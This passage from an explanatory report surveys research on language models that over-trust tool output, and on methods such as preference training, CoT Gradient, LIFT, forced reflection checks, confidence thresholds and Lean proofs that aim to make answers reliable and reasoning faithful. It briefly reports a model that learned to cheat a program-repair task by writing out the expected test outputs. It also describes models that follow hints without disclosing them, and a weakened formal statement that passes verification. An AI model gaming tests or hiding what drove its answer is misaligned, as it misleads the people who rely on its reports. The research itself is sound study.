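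The training seems to have changed more than the model's wording. The miss rate fell from 49.9 to 46.6 percent, below the rate without an interpreter, and rewording alone shouldn't supply missing steps. But on a ten-step reference solution, that is only a third of a step. GPT-5 picked the trained version in 58.2 percent of comparisons, which is probably more than chance, although GPT-5 may be biased toward arguments that look complete. The process score fell from 85.9 to 83.3, which is evidence against an improvement in reasoning. Accuracy rose by 0.6 points, well within ordinary variation.

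These results can't show that the answers came to depend less on the tool. The trained model could still find 43 with a loop and then write a better argument for it. The better argument helps a reader who wants a justified answer, but it doesn't help predict what the model will do when the loop stops too early. Giving the trained model false output and measuring how often it adopts that output would test whether the dependence had changed.

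Another possibility is that the trained model now writes fuller derivations whether or not it has a tool, and running it without the interpreter would test that. This matters for GPT-4.1 because it doesn't generate a long chain of thought, and models of that type often answered PyMath problems without running any code.

### Training that targets tool use

Yang and colleagues built 327 preference pairs, each with two responses to the same false search result. The chosen response resists the result and the rejected response adopts it. After training on these pairs, Qwen3-30B adopted 78.4 percent of false results, down from 83.1 percent, but its accuracy with correct results also fell, from 92.8 to 91.1 percent. The adoption rates of GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B fell by just over 1 percentage point.

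Other methods did no better. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers after both true and false results lowered adoption of false results by 2.5 points for Qwen3-30B and raised it slightly for the other two models. Training GPT-OSS-20B to imitate successful examples, some of which showed a model resisting false results, raised its adoption of false results by about 10 points and lowered its accuracy with correct results by about 9 points.

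All of this training concerned web search. It might work better with an interpreter, since a model can check a sum but often can't check a recent fact. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off when trying to stop models from inventing tool use when no suitable tool is available. Prompting and DPO reduced this fault but also made the models less useful.

Li and colleagues instead trained models to run code sooner and doubt Python's results less. They inserted hints by hand into a model's solutions to 30 contest problems, wherever it began a long calculation in prose or rechecked a number Python had computed. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on these examples and had it attempt 820 more problems. They then trained the final model on the first 30 examples and the new solutions that were correct and showed neither habit. The final model averaged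 81.3 percent on five problem sets, up from 77.5 percent for the starting model, and used about 30 percent fewer tokens on the AIME.

Another version, trained on 800 examples that contained only a general hint to use Python, averaged 81.8 percent. The reminders to trust the output therefore seem to have saved effort without improving accuracy. For a smaller model, the team added reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers and penalises a response if all its programs fail, but neither the reward nor the penalty is based on the written reasoning.

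Developers can also reward a model for making fewer tool calls, as Hongru Wang and colleagues do in *Acting Less is Reasoning More* (2025). This reduces tool use, but the number of calls is a poor measure of over-reliance. Suppose a correct answer to the nugget problem scores 1 and each call subtracts 0.1. The run that loops up to 1,000 and stops makes one call and scores 0.9. The run that makes a second call to find packs for 44 to 49 has what it needs for a proof but scores only 0.8. Such a penalty would favour the unjustified solution unless the model could do the second step by hand.

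### Training answers to depend on the reasoning

Another approach is meant to make the answer depend more on the chain of thought. Jia and colleagues' "CoT Gradient" method changes reinforcement learning so that only the chain-of-thought tokens contribute directly to updates of the model's weights. It leaves the rewards and the model's attempts unchanged.

A test of CoT Gradient used arithmetic problems that came with a hint attributed to a Stanford professor. The hint was right three times out of four. Under ordinary training, a small model learned to follow the hint but seldom mentioned it. With CoT Gradient, the model mentioned the hint more often in its reasoning and got more answers right when the hint was wrong.

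In another experiment, a model had to repair faulty programs and was rewarded for passing tests it could see. It learned to cheat by writing out the expected outputs. CoT Gradient didn't stop the cheating, but made it much more likely to appear in the model's reasoning.

For competition-style mathematics, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model without hints and then gave it wrong ones. The model followed them about as often as it did after ordinary training. When it followed a hint, its reasoning reflected the hint, at least implicitly, in about 90 percent of cases. The method therefore improved disclosure in the reasoning but did not make the answers more reliable.

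None of these tasks involved tools. With an interpreter, the effect would depend on whether the chain includes the program's output. If it does, the training could make the model depend more on that output. If it doesn't, the model might only have to copy "43" into its prose.

Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, train a model on reasoning that affects its answers. They replace one step with an irrelevant fact from the same domain, let the model continue, and calculate

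```
score = log P(original answer | original reasoning)
      − log P(original answer | altered reasoning)
```

The team fine-tuned models on the text that followed the altered steps, using only examples with scores between 0.5 and 8 and giving more weight to those with higher scores. On grade-school word problems, Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 0.58 to 1.33. A score of 1.33 means the original answer became about 3.8 (e^1.33) times less likely. The model's answers also became more sensitive to deleted steps, so the model probably didn't just learn to react to strange insertions.

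According to Swaroop and colleagues, a score below 0.5 usually means that the model ignored or corrected the false step, so the training leaves out examples of this useful habit. They report no significant loss of accuracy, but Mistral-7B scored 41 percent on the word problems, compared with 50 percent for the baseline, and the two confidence intervals don't overlap. A model that follows its own text more closely may also repeat more of the mistakes in it, and with an interpreter it might accept more false output.

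### Mandatory and optional checks

A developer can also add a check before the model submits an answer, without changing the model. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, compared such checks by giving Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 31 mathematics problems with calculation tools and replacing one tool result per problem with a plausible false one.

In the mandatory version, software intercepts the first answer and prompts the model to check its reasoning and tool use before resubmitting. In the optional versions, the model can have a fresh copy of itself review a result, or call a tool that tests the result by a different method. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the model received a false result.

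| Check | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 (21 of 29) | 81.5 (22 of 27) |
| Mandatory reflection | 100 (28 of 28) | 100 (27 of 27) |
| Optional fresh reviewer | 79.3 (23 of 29) | 80.0 (20 of 25) |
| Optional test by another method | 79.3 (23 of 29) | 84.6 (22 of 26) |

In one case with mandatory reflection, Sonnet had to evaluate 2x² − 2 at x = 3 and received 88/5 from the tool. It worked out that the value should be 16, repeated the call, got 16 and submitted that. In another, Haiku received only the root 8 for x² − 11x + 24 = 0. It recalled that a quadratic usually has two roots, factored the expression and found 3 as well. Substituting 8 into the equation would have confirmed that root without revealing the missing one, so the type of check matters too.

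The optional checks did little for accuracy because the models often didn't use them. They called the fresh reviewer in 7 of 54 runs and the testing tool in 19 of 55. In other runs they checked the result in their own way, for example by recalculating it. When the fresh reviewer was available, the models checked by some means in 37 runs and were right in all of them. They were right in 6 of the 17 runs without a check, which gives the overall accuracy:

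```
37/54 × 100%  +  17/54 × 35.3%  =  79.6%
```

Forcing a check in the other 17 runs might not have brought accuracy to 100 percent. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi point out that models may check mainly when an error is easy to spot, so the models' success when they chose to check could overstate how well checks would work in other runs.

The perfect scores for mandatory reflection also came under favourable conditions. The software falsified at most one result per run, so every later call returned a correct result. In 11 of the 55 runs, the model repeated its call, and in another 39 it made a different call. The problems were also easy enough for the models to solve without tools. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, where the fault persisted, models told to verify still adopted 30.4 percent of the false numbers.

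The samples are small too. On the same problems, mandatory reflection corrected eight wrong answers for Haiku and five for Sonnet. The difference for Sonnet just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The model also got a second attempt at each problem, which might have helped even if the prompt hadn't mentioned checking. A control that only asked the model to submit again would show how much the second attempt helped.

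The study scored final answers, so its results concern reliability. Reflection could help a model replace 88/5 with 16 without giving the reader any more justification for the answer. It had one small drawback, which was that each model wrongly challenged one in 31 correct tool results.

### A confidence threshold for code

Xu and colleagues tackle the opposite error, in which a model ignores correct output. Their method requires no training. When the model has written a block of code, software calculates how confident the model was while writing it:

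```
C = (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)^(1/n)
```

The block has n tokens, and qᵢ is the highest probability the model gave any token at position i. C is the geometric mean of these probabilities, so a few low values can pull it down. If C is at least 0.96, the software adds a sentence to the model's reasoning that ends "i should believe the code execution result". Otherwise it adds one that suggests improving the code or reconsidering the approach.

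Suppose a block has 100 tokens, and q is 0.99 for 96 of them and 0.5 for the other four. C is then 0.963, and the software tells the model to trust the output. If q is 0.5 for a fifth token, C falls to 0.957, and the software tells the model to think again.

The method raised the average accuracy of eight open-weight models by 4.1 to 7.5 points over five sets of problems. Some of the gains came largely from one or two sets. About 70 percent of the largest gain, for ReTool-32B, came from two contests with 30 and 40 problems. When the team set the threshold so low that the model always trusted the output, accuracy fell, which suggests the confidence score carries useful information.

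Confidence in code is different from confidence that the code settles the problem. A loop over nugget totals is easy to write, so C could be high whether the loop stops at 40 or at 1,000. In both cases the model would be told to believe the result, which is 37 for the first loop and 43 for the second, although neither loop proves its answer. C also depends only on the code, not on the interpreter's output, so in an experiment that falsified the output of simple arithmetic programs, the method would probably make models adopt more false numbers.

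The added sentences also make faithfulness harder to judge. Because they begin "I have great confidence" or "I have no confidence", a reader of the chain could mistake them for the model's own account of its reasoning, although the software wrote them.

### Machine-checked proof

A proof assistant such as Lean can settle whether an argument is valid without relying on a reader or a judge model. A person or a model writes a statement and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, the definitions and earlier results. A formal statement for the nugget problem could be:

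```
theorem nuggets :
    (¬ ∃ a b c : ℕ, 6*a + 9*b + 20*c = 43) ∧
    (∀ n : ℕ, n > 43 → ∃ a b c : ℕ, 6*a + 9*b + 20*c = n)
```

ℕ means the whole numbers from 0 upward. The second line states that no combination of packs makes 43, and the third that every larger total can be made. Checking the 957 totals from 44 to 1,000 would not prove the third line, so Lean would reject that as a proof, but it would accept a fully written-out argument that starts with the totals 44 to 49 and adds packs of 6.

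The kernel checks the proof without using any information about how the model found it. The model may have recalled it from training, tried hundreds of versions until one passed, or built it around the output of a Python search. None of this affects whether the result is justified. Lean can also carry out a finite computation as part of a proof. In the example of the six consecutive integers, once the proof shows that n is at most 6, Lean could check the remaining cases itself, so nobody would have to trust a separate Python script.

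Lean's kernel checks only the formal text of a proof, so the prose beside a result that "has a Lean proof" may still be unsound. The formal proof may also be incomplete, because an author can leave a gap with the placeholder `sorry`, which produces a warning.

Somebody also has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem. Suppose that a model replaced the third line with this:

```
    (∀ n : ℕ, n > 43 → n ≤ 1000 → ∃ a b c : ℕ, 6*a + 9*b + 20*c = n)
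```

Lean could verify this version by going through the 957 cases. "Verified in Lean" would then be true, but the result would have the same gap as the original Python loop. Reading a statement is usually much quicker than checking a proof, although in research mathematics the reader may also have to examine long definitions. The reader should also check which axioms the proof uses, since an author can add the missing claim as an axiom.

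Like a polished written proof, a Lean proof doesn't show how the model arrived at its answer. The model may have found 43 with a loop and added the proof afterwards, so a solution that presents the proof as the source of the answer could still be unfaithful.
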